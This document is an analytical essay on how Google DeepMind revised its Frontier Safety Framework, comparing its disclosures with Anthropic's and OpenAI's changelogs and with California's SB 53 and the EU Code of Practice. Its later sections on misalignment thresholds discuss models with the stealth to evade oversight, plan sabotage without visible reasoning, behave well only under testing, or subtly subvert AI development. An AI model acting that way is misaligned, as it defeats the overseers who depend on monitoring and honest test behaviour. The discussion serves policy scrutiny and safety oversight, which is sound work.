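The company seems to have had its tests running by early 2025, as planned. But it can't have fully implemented version 1.0, because that version never matched levels of protection to CCLs. The company replaced it on 4 February, so any lessons must have come from the pilot period.

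Outsiders had almost nothing to check at the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), published ten weeks after the February post, listed Framework evaluations among the company's safety checks but gave no results. The card linked to version 2.0 of the Framework, but on the day that version came out, the company had described the Framework as already in use for Gemini 2.0. It's therefore unclear which thresholds the company had tested against. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company still hadn't published a model card for it, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming".

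Google DeepMind had published detailed results by 9 May, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The company wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The Framework's safety margin is supposed to work this way, and the company's statement suggests that the tests of Gemini 2.0 had raised no alarm. By the company's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and no model reached the CBRN alert threshold until the summer.

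No published result shows that any model had set off an alert before version 2.0. If none had, the company had never had to write a response plan for a real alert or decide under the Framework whether to put a model on hold. Yet the rules for what happens after an alert are among the parts that changed most in version 2.0. The company may have learned something from planning for an alert or rehearsing one, but it hasn't described doing either.

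Google DeepMind had already listed most of the main changes as future work in version 1.0. By then it was also testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks outside the Framework. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman had also pointed out that the Framework didn't link protections to test results. So the company had these changes in mind, and a critic was asking for one of them, before anyone had much experience of using the Framework. The footnotes in version 2.0 that explain particular edits rely on threat models and general arguments and cite no test.

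The testing schedule was the clause most likely to change with experience. After months of trying to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, the company might well have found that the measure was hard to apply, or that it called for tests at the wrong times. Either problem would have been a natural explanation for removing the schedule, but the company removed it without comment.

### Cyber tests and new versions in 2025

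The September claim is more plausible, because by then the company had much more experience to draw on. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold in the spring, and the company had responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Some edits in version 3.0 of the framework fit Google DeepMind's experience that year. Between March and June, the company produced at least four dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 2.0 of the framework called for regular tests of the most powerful models, which left unclear whether each new model version needed the full set. For the May model, the company repeated only some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for everything else. Version 3.0 made this kind of selective retesting a general rule for later versions of a model.

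Google DeepMind justified this rule with the general argument that a material change may undermine the earlier case for accepting a model's risks. It didn't mention Gemini 2.5, although the rule looks like it grew out of practice.

The deletion of the CCL for cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations may also be connected to testing. *Gemini 2.5* explained that Google's three older sets of hacking challenges were relevant only to that CCL, and that they no longer showed much difference between models because two had become too easy and the third was still too hard. Version 3.0 then dropped the CCL. In November Google wrote that it had retired the old tests because they added little, but it never linked the two decisions.

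If the company deleted the CCL because it could no longer measure it well, it should have developed a better test instead. The hardest set of challenges was also starting to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the 13, and a stronger model solved three in August.

Google did build a better test for the cyber CCL it kept. It expected its existing challenges to become inadequate soon, so it developed 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest old challenges and none of the new ones, so Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google can evidently explain a change in a way readers can check, since it named the problem, the tests concerned and the replacement, but here it was explaining a change to its tests, not to the Framework.

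### The Deep Think result

The most serious trial of the Framework before version 3.0 involved Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that considers several hypotheses in parallel. In May, Google DeepMind had written that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach any CCL except the cyber one. Less than three months later, its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself.

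An alert threshold is supposed to give notice well before a CCL, but here the company had to consider both at once. It noticed the problem because, as a backup, it also tests any model that seems to be an exceptional jump. But the company might have learned from the result that its safety margin for CBRN was too thin.

It might also have shown the company that its definition was hard to apply. Fifteen experts, eight of them from the company, tried to get the model's help with specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much it would improve a motivated attacker's chances. They thought it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. The CCL in force at the time required a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", and it isn't obvious whether help with some parts is enough.

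Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has a 10% chance of getting through each, which makes the overall chance one in 10,000. If a model raises the chance to 50% for two of the stages, the overall chance becomes one in 400. The increase looks substantial as a ratio, because the novice is 25 times as likely to succeed, but small as a final probability, because the novice will still almost certainly fail.

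Seven weeks after the Deep Think card, the company replaced this definition with one based on expected harm, which depends on the final probability and on how many people would try. The experts' estimates were already a step in that direction. The company had also stressed in the card that a real attack is prone to failure and requires restricted materials and specialised skills. It could reasonably have learned that knowing a lot about weapons doesn't necessarily make an attack likely.

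Google came closest to stating this lesson two months after the revision, in a November report on another model, where it called the updated Framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It also disclosed that further analysis had found Deep Think to be below the CCL, but it didn't write that Deep Think had exposed a flaw in the old definition.

The same facts fit a less flattering account, in which the company moved a threshold soon after one of its products came close to it. Some evidence against this is that Deep Think had already launched with extra safeguards and a safety case that the company's Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed, and that Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro. The new definition therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the safeguards on either model. Still, a company that changes a threshold this soon after an alert should explain the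 change more fully than usual, and in September Google DeepMind wrote only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Google apparently drew another lesson from Deep Think, which it put into practice but did not add to the Framework. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described a formal category for models it "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and wrote that it protects them accordingly. Version 3.0 has no such category, although it came out after Deep Think. Its acceptance criteria cover models that have reached a CCL and models that haven't, so readers can't tell how the company treats a model that may have reached one.

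### Judging AI research by the company's own progress

The best candidate for a lesson from use is probably the note in version 3.0 that lets the company judge the machine learning CCLs partly by its own research progress. The company may even base the alert threshold on that evidence instead of test scores.

The 2025 reports show why Google DeepMind might have wanted to do this. It admitted in *Gemini 2.5* that it had no dedicated test for the CCL on speeding up AI progress. Instead, it used five of the seven research tasks in RE-Bench, each of which takes a human expert several hours, and left out the other two because they require internet access. If a model did too poorly on these tasks to be close to automating research, the company inferred that the model probably couldn't speed research up much either.

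RE-Bench scores were also becoming harder to interpret. A score of 1 means a model matches a good human-written solution. The company reported an average of 0.73 for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.96 for Deep Think, but it didn't think either model was close to replacing its researchers. The tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so the company had set the alert threshold above human performance. Since a high score on such tasks doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job, it makes sense to look at what happens in real research.

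However, the company justified the note only by comparing its own research effort with that of outsiders. It could have made this argument without running any tests, and it mentioned neither RE-Bench nor the missing evaluation.

The first assessment under version 3.0 also counts against the idea that RE-Bench's limits prompted the note. Google had just given itself permission to use better evidence, but it published none and again relied on RE-Bench to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't substantially accelerate AI progress. It didn't report how much the model had sped up Google's own work. The inference from RE-Bench is reasonable while scores are low, because a model that fails at a narrow set of research tasks is unlikely to transform the whole field.

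### Research, threat modelling and competitors

Research and threat modelling explain at least as much of the two revisions as testing does. The company credited "wider research" for the security levels in February, and its own research on manipulation for the new CCL in September. Its model cards from earlier in 2025 list four risk domains, which don't include manipulation, so no Framework result in those cards could have been evidence for adding it. Mowshowitz, an outside critic, called persuasion "the obviously missing category" in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* more than a year before the company added the manipulation CCL.

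Threat modelling means working out in detail how a harm could come about. For cyber risks, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, and none of this work required running a Gemini model.

For machine learning R&D, Google identified four main threats, including an untrusted AI assistant that subtly subverts the development of other systems. These threats explain the new safety cases for large internal deployments better than any published test result. Google also wrote that it doesn't try to model the threats quantitatively, because they are abstract and have no historical data. That may be why Google removed the example of doubled AI progress from the CCL.

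Threat modelling isn't fully separate from use. The company chose the scenarios for its Deep Think experts partly because of early signals from its recurrent tests, so test results can change threat models, which can then change the Framework. If "lessons learned" referred to this process, the company could have described these steps for at least one clause.

The influence of competitors is harder to judge. In the first footnote of version 3.0, the company cited Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's updated policy as part of the "broader conversation" behind the Framework. Flynn and colleagues also mentioned "evolving best practices", but didn't attribute any change to another company's policy.

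### Signs of regulation

The wording of version 3.0 suggests that regulation also influenced the changes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks before version 3.0. The table compares some of the language in the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risks | "powerful capabilities of foundation models" | "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" |
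| Basis for updating a safety case after release | "red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "post-market monitoring" |
| Purpose of reviewing the Framework | Keeping up with a better understanding of risks and benefits | Also checking that it suits "the management of systemic risk" |
| When a model's risk is acceptable | No general criteria | A section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria" |

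The most telling of these phrases is "post-market monitoring", a term from product-safety law for watching a product after it goes on sale. The AI Act also uses it, while AI researchers more often speak of monitoring after deployment. In version 3.0 the phrase appears under the heading "Post-deployment processes", which suggests that the legal term may have been added to a more technical passage.

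According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet their legal duties in California and the EU, but Google doesn't appear to have done so. Its Framework therefore probably has to satisfy regulators as well as guide its staff.

This is good evidence of influence but doesn't prove that regulation caused any particular change. A company can adopt a legal term for something it already does, so that regulators will recognise it. When Google DeepMind launched Deep Think in August, for example, it already had automated systems to flag possible misuse and people to review the flagged cases. Calling this "post-market monitoring" a few weeks later may not have changed what the company did. AI companies may also have influenced the Code, since they had published safety frameworks well before it existed and took part in consultations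 on it.

Even where a rule prompted a new section, it may not explain the section's content. A duty to state when risk is acceptable would explain why version 3.0 has acceptance criteria, but not why the company decided that any model below every CCL should pass.

The manipulation CCL shows how hard it is for people outside the company to separate these explanations. It followed both the company's own research and Mowshowitz's criticism. Harmful manipulation is also one of four main systemic risk categories in METR's (2025) sample framework, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and the EU's Code singles out the same four. Any of these influences could have been decisive, but Flynn and colleagues mentioned only the research.

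## Rivals' redlines and the new legal duties to justify changes

Google DeepMind published versions 2.0 and 3.0 without a full list of changes or a redline. Its two closest competitors were already documenting their changes better in 2025, and by January 2026 both California and the EU had rules on explaining changes to a safety framework. A company can document its changes thoroughly even when they weaken its policy.

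### Anthropic's redlines and changelog

Anthropic's web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Framework, has every version since September 2023 and dated notes on what changed. In late May 2026 the page listed eight versions. It linked redlines for four of the seven revisions (2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

The redlines therefore cover mostly small revisions. This is partly unavoidable, because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and a redline of it would be little more than one long deletion and one long insertion. But version 2.1 was a short update, and a redline would have helped readers. On its web page, Anthropic described the changes as "minor updates" and listed what it had added. In the policy's changelog, but not on the page, it disclosed that it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the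 time it developed models at the level below. It thought the commitment added needless complexity.

The changelog is more useful than the redlines because it usually gives reasons. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its entries go back to the first version. The October 2024 entry is a good comparison with Google DeepMind because the two companies loosened the same kind of rule within four months of each other. Anthropic extended the trigger for full testing from three to six months of improvements made after a model's main training run. It wrote that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. On the web page it added that its latest tests had finished three days late, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

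Because Anthropic named the clause, the problem and the occasion, readers can judge whether a three-day delay justifies doubling the interval, and they might reasonably doubt that it does. Google DeepMind gave no explanation for readers to assess when it removed its own three-month and sixfold intervals in February 2025.

Anthropic also explained some unflattering changes. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards everywhere than through theft by an employee. In July 2026 it stopped promising to share completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. It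 said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

Anthropic's changelog is weakest on the largest revision, version 3.0. The two-sentence entry describes a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post. Anthropic (2026) set out "some of the thinking behind the changes" in that post and justified the central change in the new policy's introduction. It argued that one developer can't keep the overall risk low if others don't take similar precautions, so it had turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave other changes less attention. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies. They found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why in the new policy.

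Anthropic now promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". Another two-sentence entry would hardly meet that commitment. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons for the changes, though it habitually does.

### OpenAI's twelve changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has an appendix headed "Change log" with twelve numbered items. Unlike Google DeepMind's posts, it includes removals:

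- OpenAI would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules on model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse.
- It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the risks it tracks to a list of areas that need more research.
- It dropped the "low" and "medium" capability levels because they had played no practical part in the work.
- It gave safety drills a lower priority because it was shifting to continuous test attacks on its safeguards.

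The list also gives five criteria that a capability must meet for OpenAI to track it, including that the risk be severe and measurable. OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion had failed to meet, but readers can at least use the list to guess.

Whether a company lists its removals probably affects what the public hears, because a reporter on a deadline is much more likely to notice a listed removal. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, covered the revision for Fortune the next day and reported in the headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. When Google DeepMind removed the numbers from its thresholds five months later, none of the four outlets that covered version 3.0 reported it. This is only one comparison, and manipulation makes a better headline than a missing cost factor.

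OpenAI's list has gaps too. It opens with "Key changes include", so OpenAI didn't present it as complete, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on it as a changelog. For example, none of its twelve items mentions an objection that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised according to Goldman and Kahn, that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. The sixth item describes more detailed methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, so someone reading only the list might well conclude that the testing rules had become stricter throughout.

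OpenAI's list helps readers find the changes, but its wording can also mislead, so they still have to read the clauses. Four of the twelve items begin with "Clarify". One of these covers a rule allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. "Clarify" is a mild word for such a rule, even though OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Google DeepMind's "sharpened" had the same problem.

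### What a comparison of texts reveals

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how comparing two versions helps readers. It is a model text for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. One copy compares the August 2025 text with the November 2025 text, which also takes account of California's new law. The table gives some of the differences.

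| August 2025 | November 2025 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The summary promises to publish summaries of the framework and model reports "as necessary" | The summary promises to publish them "to enable public accountability" | Stricter, because a qualification has gone |
| The developer analyses each "selected" risk | The developer analyses each "identified" risk | Possibly wider |
| The summary allows development or use only when the risk is acceptable | The summary has no such sentence | Either a lost rule or a shorter summary |
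| The part on timing comes at the end of the section on risk assessment | It comes at the start | Mainly a move |
| No section for a changelog | A section headed "Changelog" | An addition |

Hardly anyone would notice the change from "selected" to "identified" by reading one version after the other. A redline makes it obvious, even if the developer didn't think it worth mentioning.

The third row shows a limit of comparing versions. The November template still has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, which may cover what the missing sentence said. But the deletion looks alarming in a comparison, much like Google DeepMind's removal of its sentence about holds. The comparison shows only that the sentence is gone from one place, so readers have to search the rest of the document to learn whether the rule is gone too. Moved text causes a similar problem, because a redline can show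 it as one safeguard deleted and another added.

METR also included a key showing whether each passage derives from the EU Code, California's law or neither. Readers can therefore see where a clause came from, which an ordinary redline doesn't show, though the key doesn't fully explain the clause. A company could label its own revisions the same way, as the result of a law, a test or outside criticism. If Google DeepMind had done this for version 3.0, readers wouldn't have to guess whether the phrase "post-market monitoring" came from EU law.

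### California's duty to justify changes

California was the first of the two jurisdictions to require public reasons. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a week after version 3.0 came out. Its duties on frameworks have applied since January 2026 and cover "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. Google easily meets the revenue condition, and its largest models presumably meet the computing condition.

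*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that "makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework" to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The developer must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that leads to no changes meets this requirement.

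Summaries of the law can omit the duty to give reasons. National Law Review says a developer must update its framework "within 30 days of any material change". Under the statute, the developer changes its framework first and then has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. A company could therefore work under new rules for almost a month before outsiders knew about them.

The law does not define "material modification". It requires developers to describe how they decide whether a *model* has changed enough to need a new report, but not how they decide whether a change to the framework is material. A sensible reading would be that a change is material if it alters how the company does one of the ten things the law requires a framework to cover, which include setting thresholds, applying protections and internal governance. On that reading, if the law had been in force,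 Google DeepMind would have had to justify several unannounced changes in version 3.0, such as removing a cyber CCL, the sentence about holds and the approval of response plans, but it would not have had to justify repairing a link.

A company could also argue for a much narrower reading. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

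Several of Google DeepMind's CCLs fit this definition badly. A model that helps human hackers isn't acting without human oversight, so changes to the cyber uplift CCL might not count. A model that fully automates many small attacks meets the oversight condition, but the damage might be spread across thousands of incidents, none of which reaches $1 billion. Manipulation isn't among the three kinds, so if Google deleted the manipulation CCL, it could argue that California law didn't require it to explain why. The legislature instructed courts to read the law liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the wider reading, but the statute alone doesn't settle the question.

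The law also doesn't define what counts as a justification. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for its disclosures. The words "that modification" suggest that the reason has to fit the change, so a general remark about "lessons learned" shouldn't be enough for a revision with ten material changes. But the developer doesn't have to publish a redline or a complete list of changes, or keep the old version online. It may also redact what it publishes for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, as long as it describes and explains the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

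A company that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Google it is trivial. The embarrassment of a lawsuit over safety would probably matter more than the fine.

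The same penalties apply if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. These two rules make the duty to justify changes more important. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a legal reason to replace "will" with "may". Under the duty to justify changes, it should at least have to defend a material edit of this kind in public, and it risks another penalty if the reason it gives is false.

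A company can limit the reach of California's duty to justify changes by writing a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law, while the company continues to develop the Preparedness Framework as its own approach. Both companies could probably change their better-known policies without being legally required to explain why, although Anthropic has promised to record such changes anyway. Google apparently has no separate document, so the California rule probably applies directly to the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, was the framework's first revision under the law.

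### The EU's changelog

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more documentation. Its chapter on safety and security requires a changelog for "any update", "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. A company must therefore record and explain even edits it considers minor.

Companies that sign the Code must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once they have a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. In the assessment, they must record any cases where they didn't follow the framework, and why.

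But the Code doesn't guarantee that the public will see any of this. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework and its updates within five business days of approving them internally. They are required to publish no more than a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive material from what they publish. A company could therefore send regulators a full account of a change and publish a summary that doesn't mention it.

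The table compares these duties with the promise that Google made in Seoul in 2024.

| | What the company owes when it changes its framework | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Transparency about the change, including reasons | The public | None |
| California's SB 53 | The new text and a justification, for material modifications | The public | 30 days |
| EU Code | A changelog with reasons, for any update | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Five business days after internal approval |

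The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Google announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign, less than eight weeks before it published version 3.0.

Google DeepMind seems to have used the Code's rule on updates when it wrote version 3.0, because the new yearly review, like the Code's assessment, covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The rule also calls for a changelog with reasons, which the published version doesn't have.

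This doesn't show that Google broke the Code. It may have given the AI Office a fuller document with a changelog, or treated version 3.0 as its first framework under the Code, with no earlier one to update. The European Commission also wasn't yet enforcing the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they applied from 2 August 2025, but enforcement was to begin only a year later. Still, Google DeepMind evidently had a description of a good changelog available when it was revising the Framework, and publishing one would have taken very little work.

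### Whether old versions are enough

Google DeepMind could reply that it has kept every old version online, so anyone can make their own redline. This is a strength, because California's law doesn't require it, and a company that replaced its framework without keeping the old one could satisfy the law while making comparison much harder. Old versions also allow comparisons that a company might not choose to publish. A redline between versions 2.0 and 3.0 would show that the sentence about holds was removed, but a reader would have to go back to version 1.0 to see that it once said "would".

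Comparing versions is also easier than it was. A language model can list the differences between two short documents in about a minute, and a careful reader can check the list in an afternoon. By 2026, the work left to readers is, on its own, a fairly weak objection to a bare version history.

The missing reasons are a much bigger problem, because readers can't recover them by comparing versions of the framework. A comparison shows that Google DeepMind removed its testing interval, but only the company can explain why, as Anthropic did when it changed its own.

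A version history also doesn't show which changes the company considers important. A redline of version 3.0 wouldn't either, because it would have marked nearly every paragraph. A company that writes its own list of changes has to decide publicly which ones matter, and critics can point out any important change it omits, as Mowshowitz did with OpenAI. They can't do this with a bare list of dates and links, because it doesn't describe the changes.

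## April 2026 and after: the first list of changes

Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published on 17 April 2026, was the first version of the Framework to include a list of substantive changes. The list has six short entries and appears in section 5.3, which contained only dates and links in version 3.0. Critics could now check the company's account of a revision against the text, as they already could with OpenAI and Anthropic. The entries for versions 2.0 and 3.0 still contain only dates and links.

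### Two sentences in an old post

The company announced version 3.1 by editing its September 2025 post. It added the line "Updated April 17, 2026" near the top and two sentences near the end. There, Flynn and colleagues wrote that they were adding Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a new, lower kind of threshold, to "help us spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". They also said they had provided more detail on the company's risk management process.

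The rest of the post still reads as if version 3.0 were new. Its second paragraph begins "Today, we're publishing the third iteration", and the first mention of a later version comes most of the way down. Flynn and colleagues also still describe safety case reviews for "large-scale internal deployments", a category that the company dropped in version 3.1.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, describes this version as the only one without a press release. There was indeed no separate announcement, but the paper doesn't mention the edit to the seven-month-old post, which was easy to miss.

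The passage does not mention a stronger security standard, which was probably the easiest change to present as good news. As in September, the company omitted improvements as well as retreats.

### The six entries

| Entry in the list | Purpose or reason given |
|---|---|
| TCLs for CBRN risks, with a process for mitigating and accepting the risk | None in the list, but the post and section 1.2 give a purpose |
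| The exploratory misalignment domain merged with machine learning R&D, with a process for "the TCL" | None |
| Security Level 2+ for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs | To protect against "non-state actors and insider threats" |
| More detail on risk management | None |
| A description of internal governance | None |
| A glossary | None |

By the standard used for the earlier revisions, the company gave reasons for the CBRN threshold and the new security level but not for the other four changes. The glossary hardly needs a reason, but the merger of two domains does. The GovAI researcher could only suggest that the company had "presumably" combined them because they involve similar threats and need similar protections.

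A TCL marks the point at which a model may pose a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. It differs from an alert threshold, which warns that a model is getting close to a CCL but doesn't stand for a level of harm itself. There are two TCLs, one for CBRN risks and one for a model's stealth and situational awareness. (The company wrote "CBRN TCLs" in its list, although it defined only one, as Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, pointed out for the marketing trade site PPC Land.)

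Version 3.0 automatically treated a model below the CBRN CCL as acceptable. Under version 3.1, if such a model has reached the CBRN TCL, the company can't release it externally until a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable, though the release doesn't require a safety case. There are no TCLs for cyber or manipulation, so a model below the CCL in those domains still passes automatically.

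The definition has a gap if read literally. The CBRN CCL depends on expected harm, while the TCL covers a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Suppose a model adds a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The added expected harm is one death a year, which is presumably too low for the CCL. But the attack would be severe, so the model doesn't fit the TCL either. Google DeepMind would probably be concerned about such a model anyway, but the classification depends heavily on the words "significant" and "severe", which it hasn't defined.

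### Why Level 2+

In version 3.0, the company had recommended RAND's security level 2 for all three misuse CCLs. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company's examples include a dedicated insider risk team, checks of training data for signs of tampering, simulations of attacks by advanced hacking groups, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

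This purpose doesn't explain why the company had come to think level 2 was too low. Neither does the rationale beside each CCL, which the company left almost unchanged from version 3.0, where it supported the lower level. For CBRN, the company still argues that the people whom a model at that CCL would help most are unlikely to threaten its weights at the level of "OC3 groups", RAND's category for cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Those are roughly the attackers that level 2+ is meant to stop, so the argument still favors the lower level.

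A better argument for level 2+ is that it partly fixes a gap in the company's CBRN reasoning, which since version 2.0 had neglected thieves who would leak a model for others to misuse, such as an engineer with a grudge. The company may well have had this in mind but didn't write it down.

It's also hard to tell how much of level 2+ is new in practice. The company lists background checks as one of the additional measures, but elsewhere in version 3.1 it counts them among its existing "baseline controls" against employees who might misuse a model. The recommendation to other developers is stricter whether or not the company's own practice has changed.

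### What happened to the misalignment levels

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the two misalignment CCLs from version 2.0, but only as illustrations. Level 1 was for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that it could threaten human control, and level 2 was for a model that might do so even when monitored.

In its list of changes, the company reported that it had merged the misalignment domain with machine learning R&D, but not that level 1 had become a TCL or that level 2 had disappeared. Readers might guess the change to level 1 because the company mentioned "the TCL" without naming it, but they have no way to guess that level 2 is gone.

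The definition of the first level, which concerns a model's potential to undermine human control, hardly changed, but the company moved it from the CCLs, which are for severe harm, to the TCLs, which are for significant harm, without saying why. The old level was "illustrative only" and had no criteria for acceptable risk. Once a model reaches the new level, the company says it will carry out periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it says it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. This is probably a tightening overall, because having a rule that applies matters more than the move to a less serious category.

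The company can also accept a model at this level if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. This makes sense in principle, since a model that could deceive its overseers but has no tendency to do so isn't much of a threat. But the evidence for that judgment is weakest for models at this level. A model reaches this threshold because it may be able to get around basic oversight, and such a model might also behave well in tests of its propensities even if it would behave badly elsewhere.

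Version 3.1 removed level 2, which had marked the point where the main proposed safeguard stops being enough. A model that could plan sabotage without leaving any sign of it in its written reasoning would have reached a new level under version 3.0, but it now has the same status as a model whose plans are easy to read. The periodic assessments should pick up the difference, because they may take the company's defences into account, but outsiders no longer have a named threshold to ask about. However, the company had listed the protections for level 2 only as future work, so the old threshold didn't commit it to doing anything.

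### Changes missing from the list

The table shows the most important edits that the company didn't list individually, including those to the misalignment levels. The last column gives the listed change that comes closest to covering each one.

| Version 3.1 compared with version 3.0 | Direction | Closest entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly review, in place of a yearly update | Looser | None |
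| An extra condition before a later version of a model needs a new assessment | Looser | More detail on risk management |
| No capability assessment for some low-risk external deployments | Looser | More detail on risk management |
| A response plan that may change the alert threshold, in place of one that may add assessments | Probably looser | More detail on risk management |
| Review of "high-risk" internal deployments, in place of "large scale" ones | Unclear | Glossary |
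| First misalignment level now a TCL | Probably tighter | Merged domain |
| No second misalignment level | Looser | Merged domain |
| "Prevent" unacceptable deployments, in place of "reliably prevent" | Slightly looser | None |
| Protection of weights against unauthorised modification as well as theft | Tighter | None |
| Acceptance criteria without the words "for example" | Tighter | More detail on risk management |
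| Tests that allow for the computing power a model uses while answering | Tighter | More detail on risk management |

The edit to the yearly promise is the clearest example of a silent loosening. The redline below shows the start of the sentence, with the deleted word struck through and the new one in bold:

> The Frontier Safety Framework will be ~~updated~~ **reviewed** at least once a year …

Under the old wording, the company promised to publish a new version of the Framework every year. Now it can review the Framework, decide that nothing needs to change, and publish nothing. The new wording matches the yearly review that California's law requires. The company may reasonably have wanted to avoid publishing token revisions to meet a deadline. But it announced neither the promise, which it added in September, nor its removal less than seven months later. The Framework also still describes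 how governance bodies will review "the updated version", though there may not be one.

The entry about "more detail" covers the most edits and is the least informative. Some of the added detail changes when the company has to test a model, though Rijo understandably described the entry as editorial, along with those on governance and the glossary.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required a new risk assessment for any materially better version of a model, because the improvement might undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. In version 3.1, it required a full assessment only if it also believed that the improvement could undermine that case. It may use a lighter set of tests to help it decide.

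Skipping the full assessment when lighter tests find nothing saves a lot of pointless work if an update mainly improves translation. But the company might also skip it for an update that makes a model much better at chemistry, even though the full assessment exists partly to find what lighter tests miss. The rule for later versions of a model also now applies only to external deployment, a limit that version 3.0 of the framework did not have.

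A new footnote allows the company to skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, for example to a few trusted testers. A governance body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL, which is a good safeguard. The exception also makes sense because outside experts who help assess a model need access before the assessment is finished. But it isn't limited to testers. The glossary defines these deployments as small, private releases to "particular external groups or organizations", which could include a trial with a business customer.

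The change to response plans applies when a model sets off an alert but is still quite far from the CCL. Under version 3.0, the company might respond by adding further assessments, while under version 3.1 it may instead change the alert threshold. It could already adjust thresholds when progress was making its safety buffer too thin, so that alerts came earlier. In the new case the company thinks the danger is still distant, so the natural adjustment is to make the next alert come later.

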